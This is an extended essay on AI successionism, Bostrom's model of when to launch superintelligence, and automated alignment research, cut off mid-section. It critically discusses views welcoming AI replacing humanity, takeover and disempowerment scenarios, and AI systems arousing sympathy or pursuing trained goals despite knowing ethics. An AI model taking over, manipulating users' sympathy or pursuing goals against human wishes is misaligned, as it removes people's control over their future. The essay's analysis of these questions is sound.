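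Sutton also appeals to the history of the universe. Dust formed stars, stars made planets, and planets gave rise to life. Living things are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. Parents, for example, can produce an intelligent child without knowing what intelligence is. Sutton thinks the world is now entering an age of design, in which intelligent beings understand how minds work and can change them deliberately. In the abstract of his 2026 talk *The future of AI*, he calls AI the inevitable next big step in the universe's development and recommends embracing it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

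Present-day AI does not fit this picture very well. Developers design the training process but not the model's internal workings, which they only partly understand. In that respect they are closer to parents than to engineers. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* (2025) reports that Sutton describes philosophy as a hobby and spends his days programming.

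He also has a more down-to-earth reason. He thinks the current state of the world is pretty bad, and that people who agree should be more open to change. Patel replied that a Russian in the 1900s who was fed up with the tsar would have been wise to ask what kind of change was coming before supporting it.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, tries to derive its case from physics. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who worked on quantum computers and later founded the AI hardware company Extropic, started the movement in 2022 under the name Beff Jezos. He drew on work in thermodynamics about systems that absorb energy and give off heat. One result, due to the chemist Gavin Crooks, compares the probability of a microscopic process with that of the same process running backwards:

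P(forward) / P(backward) = e^(Q / kT)

Q is the heat the process releases, T is the temperature of the surroundings, and k is a constant of nature. If Q is ten times kT, the forward process is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse, so matter that has released a lot of heat rarely returns to its earlier state. The physicist Jeremy England suggested that matter with a steady energy supply may therefore drift towards structures that are good at absorbing and releasing energy, and that this might help to explain life. Verdon extends the idea to economies and AI, which he sees as ever better ways of capturing energy. He thinks people should go along with the universe's tendency to produce them. Vox quotes him as writing that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

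Crooks's equation does not support this conclusion, because it compares a process with its own reverse and does not rank possible futures by how much heat they release. Heat is also not a plausible measure of what is good. A forest fire releases energy far faster than the living forest did, and the sun gives off roughly 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses. If Verdon replies that intelligence is what counts, he needs a reason to value it that thermodynamics does not supply. It is also odd to urge people to assist a law of nature, since an irresistible tendency does not need their help. If people can resist it, they still need to know whether they should. Verdon calls e/acc a "meta-religion" that is about "having faith", and this may describe it more accurately than calling it physics.

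Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research firm, sets stricter requirements for a successor than the others do. He defines a "worthy successor" as a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly have it, rather than humanity, determine the future path of life. It must be conscious, ideally with a much richer range of experience than ours. It must also have autopoiesis, a biological term for a system's ability to continually produce and renew itself. Faggella uses the term for a mind's ability to keep expanding its powers and discovering new kinds of value.

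Faggella's argument starts from the idea that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing there is. He compares it to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. When worms were the most advanced animals, the world had no music or friendship, and no worm could have imagined them. Minds far beyond ours might likewise find things worth having that we cannot imagine. If so, Faggella thinks, people who insist that humans keep control forever are like worms who would have stopped evolution at their own stage.

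Much of this is plausible. It would be a strange coincidence if the first species able to build a civilisation were also the best possible one. But the argument is about what minds could be like, and it doesn't support any particular AI system that a company is about to release. By Faggella's standard, a very capable machine that lacked either trait would be an unworthy successor, and replacing humanity with it would destroy what he wants to preserve.

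### What if the machines feel nothing?

If AI systems took over and spread through the galaxy, building, calculating and trading, but had no conscious experience, most successionists would have to count the outcome as a catastrophe, because their case rests on the value of the successors' lives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared such a world to a Disneyland without children, since nobody would be there to enjoy it.

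Whether this could happen depends on what consciousness is. Functionalists think that the right kind of information processing is enough, whatever it runs on. Moravec's brain surgery relies on this, since the patient is supposed to notice no difference. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* defends the opposing view that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. On that view, conscious AI is unlikely if AI continues on its current path, and becomes more plausible only as AI becomes more brain-like or life-like.

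Nobody has a test that settles whether AI systems are conscious. Asking the systems does not help much, because a language model trained on billions of human sentences can talk about feelings whether or not it has any. Commercial pressures distort the answers further. Some developers train their assistants to deny being conscious, while users often grow attached to chatbots that appear to have an inner life.

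AI systems may be conscious, and if they are, keeping billions of them as tools could make humans responsible for suffering on an enormous scale. Sutton argued at the Toronto panel that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. He did not want every system to be free, and gave self-driving vehicles as an exception, but he thought some might one day be more like citizens than tools. These concerns are a reason to investigate AI welfare and perhaps to grant some systems rights. They are a much weaker reason to let AI replace humanity, since citizens normally live alongside other citizens. Granting rights by mistake would also be easier to correct than allowing succession by mistake, because after succession there might be nobody left to notice the error.

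Consciousness alone would not make an AI a good successor, as Paul Christiano argued in a 2018 essay about when an unaligned AI would be morally valuable. He distinguished two properties that people tend to confuse, being able to suffer in a way that matters morally and having preferences that it would be good to satisfy. A cruel dictator has the first property, so it would be wrong to torture him, but that is no reason to give him control of the world. Conversely, an AI without feelings could in principle want a future full of happy people and animals, and might look after it well. Christiano thought that an AI's preferences matter more for the long-run future.

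He took the possibility of a good unaligned successor seriously. Building one might be easier than making an AI do what people intend, in which case it could serve as a fallback if alignment failed. One candidate he considered was an AI that had emerged from a process much like human evolution and would have been generous to beings like us if our positions had been reversed. But he warned against relying on sympathy, because AI systems may become very good at arousing it. Later events support his warning. When OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT in 2025, some users mourned it like a friend, though hardly anyone would say it was fit to run the future.

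### Whose future it is

Many people feel they should not have to win this argument to survive. A family can stay in its house without showing that no other family would make better use of it. Similarly, humans may be entitled to go on living, having children and making their own decisions even if a better species is conceivable. Vox's article makes the related point that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us".

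One critic of successionism compares it to an offer to replace a forest with artificial plants that are greener, smell nicer and attract more birds. When you say you like real plants, the person making the offer asks exactly what you like about them and promises more of every feature you name. You could lose the argument and still be right to refuse, because your list of features was incomplete. An incomplete definition of value becomes more dangerous when a powerful system pursues it to its limit. For example, if we defined value as complexity, random noise would be close to perfect.

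Successionists can answer that forests can be improved. Loggers cut down about 96 percent of the old-growth redwoods on the American west coast, and few people would object if someone brought back the giant trees and left out the mosquitoes. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks nothing could be better than what exists. But it doesn't remove the risk of leaving out something important, which matters more when nobody can restore the original.

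A harder objection to the appeal to self-defence is that if people may protect their own future without justifying it in neutral terms, AI systems and the companies that build them might claim the same right. Part of the answer is that a right to defend what you have doesn't entitle you to take what others have. That would rule out an AI takeover, but it would not stop AI systems from slowly and lawfully outbidding humans for land, energy and influence in a fair market. Anyone who wants to prevent this gradual disempowerment needs a further principle about what people are owed.

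A more promising objection is that nearly all of the eight billion people now alive have never agreed to hand over the world. Even Sutton insists on something close to this. He told Patel that change should be voluntary, not imposed on people, and called this a very important point. He also warned against feeling entitled to always have things our way because humans were here first, and he thinks it is aggressive to demand that the whole future develop as one person wishes.

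His principle seems to leave no room for succession any time soon, because a small group that replaced humanity would impose its will on the future more thoroughly than any conqueror has. But succession could be voluntary. People could choose to augment themselves, have Moravec's operation, or raise artificial children, and others could decline. After many generations there might be no unmodified humans left, though no one had been forced to change.

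Sutton replies that most people have never had much influence over what happens. They do not control nuclear weapons, and even citizens of democracies often feel that they do not control their governments. This is true, and a strong complaint against the present order. But a voter with little influence can still hope to gain more, and a lasting transfer of power to AI would end that hope.

### Speed or care

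People who want an AI successor disagree about how fast it should come. Verdon is the clearest advocate of speed. Page seems to have leaned the same way, since Tegmark recounts him worrying that paranoia about AI would delay a digital utopia. Moravec did not campaign for haste, but he warned that a virus or asteroid would eventually wipe out humanity if it gave up technological progress.

Sutton's position is less clear. He opposes centralised control based on fear and prefers decentralised cooperation, but his argument for succession includes no reason to hasten it. Faggella favours care because he thinks a race between companies or countries could easily produce an unworthy successor, and he supports international coordination to avoid this. His interview series also includes people with a much gentler idea of a successor. In the episode *Joe Carlsmith*, the successor is a wiser civilisation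 that uses AI, and Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, is very far from wanting the next AI model to replace everyone.

Faggella's position follows more naturally from successionist premises than Verdon's does, because a successionist who thinks on a cosmic scale should be more willing to wait than anyone else in the debate. If what matters is the total value of a future that will last a billion years, and that value is spread evenly over time, then waiting a century to choose the successor would lose one ten-millionth of it. If the extra century raised the chance of a good successor by even a hundredth of a percentage point, the expected gain would be a thousand times the loss.

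Two serious arguments for hurrying still remain. The first is that something else might destroy humanity before it builds a successor, leaving no intelligence at all. If that risk were 0.1 percent a year, humanity would have about a 90 percent chance of surviving a century. If a successor built today had a 50 percent chance of being good, waiting a century would then be worthwhile only if it raised that chance above about 55 percent. If the risk were 0.01 percent a year, the chance would only have to rise above about 50.5 percent.

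The case for haste therefore holds only if the risk from other sources is high and there is little hope of improving the successor. The risk from asteroids, which Moravec cites, is far too small. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) puts all natural risks together at about one in 10,000 per century. Engineered diseases and nuclear war are far more dangerous, but people can reduce those dangers directly, and rapid progress in AI may well increase them.

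The other argument is that the successor will improve itself. A superintelligence should be better at moral philosophy than we are, so it would work out what is valuable even if its makers had not. Page's confidence in the outcome seems to require something like this. But an agent can know what is valuable without caring about it. A con artist may understand that fraud is wrong. An AI could become an expert on ethics, able to predict what any philosopher would say, and still pursue whatever its training had happened to instil. Someone who thinks that all sufficiently intelligent minds end up wanting the same good things has a reason to worry less, but relying on that theory means risking a great deal on something unproven.

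Haste also affects what kind of successor people would get. Companies in a race select for models that write good code and bring in revenue. No developer checks whether its next model has a rich inner life or would discover new forms of value, and nobody would know how to check. If such a race produced a worthy successor, it would be by chance.

The hope of saving people from disease and ageing is a separate reason for rapid progress, and it is hard to reconcile with the version of successionism in which humans disappear.

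### Who is attracted to the idea

In September 2025, Faggella hosted an invitation-only "Worthy Successor" symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences. A Vox reporter attended on condition that she quote only the keynote speakers by name, and published her account in May 2026. Faggella told the audience they could ask questions that would forever tie their moral aspirations to "23 chromosomes", or ask "the cosmic questions". Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, argued that AI should remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella called him brave for coming and said he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

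Over drinks afterwards, a biologist suggested that AI should work out how best to merge with humans and that people should then "take it off the leash". He expected only a select group to survive the change. A researcher from a major AI company was content for humans not to survive at all, because AI systems had learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them.

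Vox concludes that successionism is not a fringe view and is becoming highly influential, noting that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and policy think tanks attended the event. Their attendance is weak evidence for this. Carson also attended, as did some transhumanists, who want to enhance people with technology and keep some version of humanity going. An invited audience can show that a few insiders hold the view, but not how many of their colleagues do.

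Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, has tried to explain why successionism appeals to people who build AI. He thinks they are uncomfortable because most of them know the argument that minds far more powerful than ours would be hard to control, yet they are working to create such minds and, like almost everyone, want to be the hero of their own story. Other sources of discomfort include sadness at the prospect of becoming obsolete, dread of extinction, the wish to be on the winning side of history, and a long experience of technology making life better. In his view, successionism relieves all of these by letting builders believe they are helping to bring about the next stage of evolution and take pride in the loss of human control.

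Kulveit sees the spread of this view as cultural evolution. People constantly recombine old ideas, such as contempt for human failings or the belief that history has a direction, and the combinations that reduce discomfort spread whether or not they are true. AI systems may help spread them, since chatbots that talk about partnership and cosmic purpose tend to keep their users' attention.

One objection is that someone might accept successionism because it is comforting and still be correct. Belief in AI catastrophe can also be explained psychologically. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that people enjoy this belief because it makes them feel they know a hugely important secret, and a person who is sure of doom may find relief in knowing that failure would not be their fault. Other critics doubt that the builders feel the tension. Perhaps most of them simply expect technology to turn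 out well and have never worried about it.

Kulveit set aside whether the view is true in his explanation, although he considers it false and dangerous. He answers the objection by saying that in ethics and questions about the far future, a clever person can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position. He thinks people often choose reasons in these subjects to fit beliefs they already hold. He also says that almost no philosophers endorse these forms of successionism. That is a reason to give the view's popularity inside AI companies very little weight as evidence, though Faggella's and Hanson's arguments still need answers on their merits.

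If his account is right, successionism should be more common among people who build advanced AI than among equally well-informed people who don't. Even if a survey found this, the reason could be that people who already liked the idea of artificial successors went into AI because of it. Moravec, for example, was writing about machine descendants decades before frontier models existed, so guilt about building them could not have led him to the idea.

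## The view that delay costs more lives than it saves

About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing. If superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths, each year of delay would cost tens of millions of lives. Some people therefore want superintelligence soon, even though it might kill everyone, because they expect to die without it anyway. Unlike successionists, they want AI for the sake of people alive now.

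*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives the most detailed version of this argument. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* had persuaded many people to take the dangers of AI seriously. In response to the title of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he writes that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He compares developing superintelligence to a risky operation for severe heart disease, which might kill the patient today, but without which the disease will kill them before long. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette because a healthy person can simply decline to play.

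### What fast AI might do for medicine

Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* explains how AI might speed up medicine. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, imagines millions of copies of AI systems that are smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields. They would work at 10 to 100 times human speed, design experiments, and direct laboratory robots or human assistants to carry them out. He stresses that he doesn't mean software that only analyses existing data.

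Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools, such as gene editing or better microscopes. He thinks they could come at least ten times as often with many more talented researchers. A tiny number of people make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

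In a passage that Lockwood quotes in notes on the essay, Amodei predicts that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that a century of progress could happen in one year, because cells need time to grow, animal experiments can take months, and human trials often take years.

Extending life is a bolder promise than curing disease. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease* quotes Amodei suggesting that life expectancy could double to 150, which he considers "on trend" because it nearly doubled in the twentieth century. This argument is weak because much of the earlier gain came from saving infants and children, and medicine can't repeat that gain. To reach 150, it would have to slow or reverse ageing, which no treatment has yet done in people. A trial that directly measured whether a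 drug extends life by decades would also take decades, no matter how intelligent its designers were.

### A gamble on 1,400 years

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, because global life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He also assumes that a successful launch would give everyone the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties, about 0.07 percent a year. At that constant rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average (1 divided by 0.0007).

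If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives more expected years of life when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below about 97 percent. If each later year were also twice as good as a year now, the limit would rise to 98.6 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the limit would fall to 33 percent.

In the online discussion of the paper, Bostrom warned against reading this as a claim that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. The formula shows only that average life expectancy would rise. It also has limited practical use, because few people want to give up superintelligence forever. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares, who propose an indefinite ban, seem to favour building it eventually.

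### What a year of delay costs

If people can choose when to launch, they have to compare the deaths during a delay with the safety gained by waiting. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.75 percent of a world population of 8.2 billion.

Suppose a launch today would have a 20 percent chance of killing everyone. If everyone waits a year, 0.75 percent of people die before the launch. For as many people to survive on average as with a launch today, the later launch must have an 80.6 percent chance of success. A year's delay therefore saves lives if it cuts the risk from 20 percent to below 19.4 percent. When the starting risk is very small, the cut has to be close to 0.75 percentage points.

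This sum slightly overstates how many deaths waiting would cause, since even excellent medicine would not prevent every death. It also counts people instead of years of life, but that makes little difference if everyone who survives can expect to live another 1,400 years.

Bostrom's timing model uses a death rate more than three times the real one. He turns an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, which would mean about 205 million deaths a year in today's population. In reality, most people have a low risk of death now and a much higher one decades later.

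The assumed death rate greatly affects the optimal wait in Bostrom's model. If the starting risk is 20 percent and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year, the first year of waiting cuts the risk by 2 percentage points. That is almost the same as the reduction needed to justify a year's delay at a 2.5 percent death rate, so the optimal wait is only eight months. At a death rate of 0.75 percent, it is about 11 years, by which time the risk is down to 6 percent. That wait would be slightly shorter if the calculation accounted for people now alive becoming more likely to die as they age.

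Someone can therefore accept nearly all of Bostrom's reasoning and still want to slow AI down. Amodei (2026) takes roughly this position in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But he wants AI companies to slow down, because he believes even one or two extra years of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. A two-year delay would lead to the deaths of at most about 1.5 percent of the people now alive. If Amodei is right about the safety gain, the delay would save far more people than that.

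### How the answer changes

Bostrom tests his model under many assumptions. The table shows how long he would wait if safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Every row uses the 2.5 percent death rate, and each adds one assumption to those in the row above.

| Assumptions | 5% starting risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts the same | no wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
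| Later years count 3% less per year | no wait | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | no wait | no wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years add less and less value | no wait | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting, which gives less weight to years further in the future, reduces the benefit of a longer life. At 3 percent a year, the 1,400 years are worth only about 33 years today, while the 40 years people already expect are worth about 18. The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching then falls from 97 percent to 44 percent.

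A better life after the launch is instead a reason to launch sooner, because each year of waiting also delays the improvement. If the improvement is large enough, impatient people should want to launch sooner than patient ones. The death rate also matters less in this case. With discounting, doubled quality of life and a 20 percent starting risk, using the real death rate lengthens the wait from nothing to almost two and a half years.

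The last row assumes that ten more years mean more to someone with 30 left than to someone with 1,390 left. Bostrom takes the size of this effect from health economics, and it is fairly mild. Applied to plain years of life, it implies that a person with 40 years left would accept a coin flip between dying today and having a little over 100 years left. Many people would refuse that bet, and they should want longer waits than the table shows.

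Launching at the recommended time can still be very dangerous. If the risk starts at 50 percent and the assumptions in the last row hold, people would wait more than eight years and then launch with a 21 percent chance of killing everyone.

In Bostrom's model, the recommended wait is longest when safety work progresses at a moderate speed. With a starting risk of 50 percent and no discounting, the best choice is to launch immediately if safety work removes only 1 percent of the remaining risk each year, because waiting would reduce the risk too little to make up for the deaths in the meantime. The best wait is 9.4 years if the figure is 10 percent, but only 1.7 years if it is 90 percent, because the work is soon done.

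Age may matter most. A healthy 20-year-old already has about the same risk of death as Bostrom assumes for everyone after a successful launch, so they lose very little from a few years' delay. Someone in their mid-eighties may have a 10 percent chance of dying within the year. If safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, then under the same formula that person should favor launching at any risk below roughly 50 percent. Bostrom concludes that old, sick and poor people should generally want superintelligence sooner than comfortable, secure people. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore make the best launch date earlier.

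Bostrom considers the reply that someone who reaches 70 has already had a full life. Giving less value to later years would favour the young and lead to much longer waits. He thinks people who hold this view confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it, which the new medicine is supposed to remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life in exchange for excellent health.

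### Moving fast, then pausing

Bostrom advises moving quickly until superintelligence is possible, then pausing briefly before using it widely. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He reasons that researchers could learn much more from the actual system than from weaker ones.

In one of his scenarios, superintelligence is five years away, the risk is 20 percent, and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, then 25 percent a year for the following year, and more slowly after that. The best plan is then to pause for about four months and launch a little over five years from now. If developers could build the system immediately, they should do so and pause for 1.3 years before launching. By his figures, this would bring the launch forward by four years and raise the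 risk from about 8 percent to about 10 percent.

Bostrom also considers the case where developers can test the system during the pause. A dangerous system usually fails the tests and a fairly safe one usually passes, although the tests can't reliably tell a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. The best plan is then to launch if the results are good and keep working if they are bad, instead of setting a launch date in advance.

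This argument depends on Bostrom's assumptions that there will be a burst of safety progress at the end and that developers will be willing to stop when it comes. He adds that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good and that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom's best-known earlier paper on this question, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In it, he estimated how many people could live if humanity spread through the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains our own. The supercluster has about ten trillion stars, and he assumed that each could support ten billion people. On these numbers, every second of delay in settling it loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

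Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though this argument seems to favor speed overwhelmingly. His reason is the same one that a successionist who thinks on a cosmic scale has for accepting a delay. Over a future of a billion years, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of ten million years. If only people now alive count, the same reduction is worth a delay of about 16 months at the actual death rate.

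The two papers are consistent because they differ in whose lives count. In the 2003 paper, Bostrom mainly takes an impersonal view, on which it is good to bring more happy lives into existence. In the 2026 paper, he takes a person-affecting view, on which an act matters only through its effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. He had already written in 2003 that someone with a person-affecting view should put more emphasis on speed. He also says that he would not endorse this view all things considered, and that he examined it as one part of a more complicated ethics.

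The person-affecting view fits many ordinary judgements, such as that a couple who decide not to have a third child do not wrong the child they might have had. It also avoids a disturbing result of the impersonal view, under which a century's delay would be justified if it cut the risk of extinction by one in ten million, even though everyone now alive would die waiting.

But the person-affecting view has strange results too. Suppose a government buries nuclear waste carelessly and it poisons people in 300 years. A more careful policy would have changed daily life in small ways, so different couples would have met and had different children. The victims would then never have existed, so the careless policy made no particular person worse off. A strict person-affecting view has trouble explaining what was wrong with that policy.

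Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, raised a related objection in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He argued that if everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died, practically any politician would call it a catastrophe, although nobody now alive would lose a year of life. He also argued that if earlier generations had considered only people then alive, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people in the distant future.

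Surveys give each side some support. When Stefan Schubert and colleagues asked people in 2019 to compare extinction with a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone, most did not think extinction was uniquely bad. More did when told that the future would be extremely good if humanity survived.

Most people probably care about future generations to some degree, and even a little concern changes Bostrom's results. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the model for people who would give up a tenth of their expected years for the sake of everyone who comes later. With a starting risk of 20 percent and moderate safety progress, the optimal wait grew from 8 months to 11 years, the risk at launch fell from about 19 percent to 6 percent, and people could still expect about 1,000 more years of life.

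Giving weight to future people doesn't justify delaying AI forever, because humanity faces other dangers in the meantime. Binder weighed those dangers against the risk from AI in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021). He was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent from AI, and he warned that people who care only about their own survival would have reason to accept even more risk.

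Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, thinks a pause in AI development would gravely harm billions of living people by holding back medicine, and that its supporters mostly care about people who may never exist. He also denies that the reasoning in *Astronomical Waste* applies to an AI takeover, because AI systems could go on to build a civilisation of their own, whereas an asteroid that killed everyone would leave no civilisation behind.

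His second argument depends on whether the lives of those AI systems would have value. In his first, he is right that people would die because of delay, but he is unfair to many of the people he criticises. If a year's delay cuts the risk of extinction by 2 percentage points, it saves far more living people than die because of it, so the case for delay need not depend on future generations.

### Gambling with other people's lives

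A company that launches a dangerous superintelligence also risks the lives of people who never agreed to it, whereas a heart patient who chooses to have an operation bears the risk alone. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls accelerationism abhorrent in the present circumstances. He is 58 and says his chance of reaching 65 depends on what AI companies do.

Supporters of rapid progress answer that delay also takes lives without consent. A woman dying of cancer, for example, never agreed to a slowdown that kept a cure from her. They argue that if imposing a risk of death on everyone requires everyone's agreement, then so does imposing a ban.

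The two cases differ somewhat, because most people would blame the woman's death on cancer and not on whoever slowed down research, and patients do not normally have a right to a cure that puts strangers in danger. But a government that forbids research is actively intervening, and it owes an explanation to the people who would have benefited. The objection is therefore stronger against companies that take the risk on their own authority than against a society that openly debates the danger and chooses to go ahead.

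Another commenter pointed out that Bostrom's first formula assigns the same value to a launch with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone and a launch that is certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second plan monstrous, yet it is arguably better, because humanity would survive. Bostrom replied that life expectancy isn't the only thing that matters, and that deliberately killing people differs from allowing a risky technology to develop. His reply is reasonable, but it means that his calculation alone can't justify a real launch.

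Many people also want things that a count of life-years leaves out. Jan Kulveit, the alignment researcher who studied the appeal of successionism, mentioned wanting one's children to be happy, wanting the world not to end, and wanting to live in a world one understands. Bostrom accepts that people have such wishes, but points out that concern for children favours a longer wait, while concern for ageing parents favours a shorter one.

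### Cures without superintelligence

The saying that everyone dies if nobody builds superintelligence is true only if nothing else could stop ageing. Less powerful AI could also speed up medicine, and Amodei's proposal would slow the growth of AI capabilities while still letting laboratories use existing systems. If careful development delivered the same cures ten years later, about 8 percent of the people now alive would die in those ten years. That is an enormous loss, but a reduction in risk of more than 8 percentage points would outweigh it.

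Bostrom agrees that such progress would change his answer. He thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence if people became confident that medicine would reduce age-related decline by 90 percent within five years. In one of his scenarios, the system already exists and has a 50 percent risk. The best pause before launching it is 1.3 years, but this rises to 6.3 years if people gain a 1,400-year life expectancy before the launch.

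He thinks death rates are unlikely to fall sharply soon without superintelligence, since new treatments need long trials and then have to reach billions of people. But a superintelligence would face many of the same delays, yet in his models death rates can fall as soon as it launches. He also doesn't estimate how likely a medical breakthrough is without superintelligence, although he examines the pace of safety work in great detail.

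Cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them, would also reduce the number of lives lost to delay, if it worked. Bostrom thinks there is at least a somewhat decent chance that existing methods preserve people well enough to be revived, but very few people have signed up.

The 1,400-year figure is also an assumption. If a successful launch gave people 60 more years instead, the best wait, given a 20 percent risk and moderate safety progress, would grow from 8 months to nearly 11 years, even with Bostrom's high death rate. The argument also assumes that the treatments would reach everyone. If only 3,000 billionaires lived for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours.

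### Survival without power

Bostrom's models allow only two outcomes, a successful launch or one in which people die. An AI takeover that left most people alive would not fit well into either. Bostrom notes that the probability of catastrophe can stand for the expected share of people who die, so a takeover that killed nobody would not increase it. If the AI also provided good medicine, the end of human self-government would count in the calculation as a complete success.

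The calculation could include a penalty for losing control, but its size depends on what life would be like afterwards and on what people value. Someone who mainly wants to see their grandchildren grow up might accept a comfortable life governed by machines, while someone who thinks people should govern themselves might refuse it even if it came with a thousand years of good health.

A LessWrong commenter known as cousin_it worried about a worse outcome, in which a few powerful people with AI systems that obeyed only them could keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Another commenter replied that the powerful would have no economic reason to do this, since machines would do all the work better. Cousin_it answered that powerful people have often wanted to dominate others for its own sake.

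Long lives would make a future of servitude far worse. If a year of servitude is as bad as a year of freedom is good, then 1,400 years of servitude are as bad as Bostrom's best outcome is good. Replacing servitude with freedom would then be worth twice as much as replacing death with freedom. When the overall danger is small, shifting about 0.4 percentage points of probability from servitude to freedom would be enough to justify a year's delay.

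## The view that faster AI research is the way to safe AI

In Bostrom's models, the best time to launch superintelligence depends on how quickly safety work reduces the risk. Many people at the leading AI companies hope to speed up this work by having AI systems do most of it, an approach they call automated alignment research. They doubt that human researchers alone could finish in time, so they worry that slowing AI down would delay the systems that could make AI safe.

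OpenAI announced a plan of this kind in 2023. Its Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, wanted to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and run many copies of it. The team broke up in 2024 after both men left, and Leike went to Anthropic, where he co-wrote a 2026 experimental study of the same idea. OpenAI now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such a system could work on either alignment or making AI more capable.

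### Why safety might need speed

Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment research has far more promising directions than people to pursue them. AI systems could fill the gap, and each new model might do better alignment research than the last. People would then only have to align a system slightly more capable than the ones already helping them, and repeat the process, rather than align a superintelligence by themselves. Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) gives automated alignment research a central role in his picture of how humanity might solve the alignment problem.

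This argument doesn't yet support going faster. If AI speeds up safety research and capability research by the same factor, the dangers and the solutions both arrive sooner, but in the same order. Going faster helps only if AI speeds up safety research more than capability research, or if waiting causes some other harm.

Waiting could make things worse by letting less careful developers take the lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a company develops good safety practices, attracts staff and customers because of them, and so pushes rivals to copy them. He thinks this works best for the leading company, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He denies that the strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and he wants the industry to slow down. But in *Anthropic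 Versus Anthropic*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz relays a critic's list that attributes to the company the claim that "you can't do safety from second place".

In a later post, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that a company with this strategy pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as to improve safety. The harm outweighs the benefit if even the best company's safety work is inadequate. A lead also helps only if the leader is willing to give some of it up for safety work. The leading American companies are often only a few months apart, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, so a careful leader can do at most a few months of extra safety work before a rival catches up. Anthropic used some of that time in November 2026, when it postponed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

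Supporters of speed also warn of a computing overhang, a stock of chips that builds up while nobody has the software to make full use of it. Suppose a pause stops progress in algorithms for three years while the number of chips doubles every year. The first company to build a capable AI researcher after the pause could run eight times as many copies as before. In the standard model of self-improvement, software would then initially improve eight times as fast if λ is 1, and about 2.8 times as fast if λ is 0.5. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in a 2023 essay that reaching advanced AI sooner would probably lead to a slower takeoff because the overhang would be smaller.

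The overhang argument applies to a pause that leaves chip production alone, but not to one that also limits chips. Moving fast also increases the supply of chips, because successful AI products attract the money to build more of them. Altman was reportedly seeking trillions of dollars for chip production a year after his essay. Much of the overhang already exists if Chan and colleagues are right that one company's chips could run millions of expert-level AI researchers. The argument was probably stronger ten years ago, when a human-level AI researcher would have had far fewer chips to run on.

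### The weak-to-strong experiment

In April 2026, Anthropic published a test of whether AI agents can do alignment research on their own. The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, a stand-in for the problem of people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A small model, the teacher, labels which of two chatbot replies is better, making many mistakes. A larger model then learns from those labels. Ideally, it learns the intended task without copying the teacher's mistakes.

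Researchers measure success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

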